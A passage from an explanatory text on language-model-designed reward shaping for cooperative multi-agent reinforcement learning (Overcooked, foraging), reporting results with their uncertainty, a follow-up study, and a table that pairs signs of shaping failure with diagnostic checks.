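| language model with tools and incentive measurements | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The full method had the highest average in every task, but five runs leave much uncertainty. In Forced Coordination, the 95% interval for its advantage over hand-written shaping ran from −8.8 to 50.3 points. With twice as much training, the intervals for its advantage over each of the three alternatives included zero. The chosen reward's return was 128.7 in the run used to select it, but averaged 87.2 in the five new runs and about 68 in the five runs for the credit test. Reporting only the selection run would have greatly overstated the result.

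The researchers ran each search once, with two agents and one language model, and had to design separate diagnostics for Overcooked and foraging. The module judges single actions, and an action that looks bad now may help later. The rewards are also not potential-based, so selecting them by task return doesn't guarantee that they preserve the original equilibria. Retraining one chef against a frozen partner would be a useful additional test.

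A follow-up, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), let the language model choose its own evidence by reading code, examining recorded episodes and writing analyses. The model developed one reward program on several training scenarios, and new agents then learned with that program in scenarios the model had not seen. In two such simulated battles, the average win rate over ten runs each was 89.9%, compared with 84.2% when the model saw only standard training reports and 51.0% with built-in shaping. The investigation took 155 requests to the language model instead of 18. Urgun ran each search only once, so the ten runs show how training varies under one reward, but not how much rewards would vary between searches. Urgun had also looked at one of the two battles in pilot tests.

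### Signs of failure

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table pairs each sign with a check that helps to tell them apart.

| Sign | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| agents move in loops | a bonus that the return journey doesn't cancel; a mistake in the potential code; an environment reward that pays for the loop | add up the shaping and environment rewards separately over one lap |
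| high shaped return, low task return | a bonus for events that don't lead to success; a leftover final potential | count how many rewarded events led to success |
| one idle agent | no credit for its contribution; a partner that can do the whole job; waiting is its best response | list who receives each bonus; replace the agent with one that does nothing |
| results vary between runs | several equilibria; too little exploration; too few test episodes | score the same agents on more episodes, then record the outcome of each run |
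| quick start, poor final result | a hint that favours a poor equilibrium | compare with unshaped agents after longer training |
| behaviour collapses without shaping | the behaviour is not an equilibrium of the original game; outdated value estimates | correct the estimates and retrain one agent |

If replacing an idle agent with a passive one leaves the team's return unchanged, the idle agent wasn't contributing. The shaping may not be the cause, because some tasks need only one active agent. In Forced Coordination, however, the team can't succeed without the supplier, so an idle supplier points to a problem with credit assignment.

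Some failures don't show up in the returns. In one Overcooked kitchen, Urgun's language model examined eight episodes by agents trained with the built-in shaping and found that they never used the second pot. The agents were delivering about nine soups per episode, so the problem wasn't apparent from their return. With a revised reward, they used both pots and delivered about twelve.
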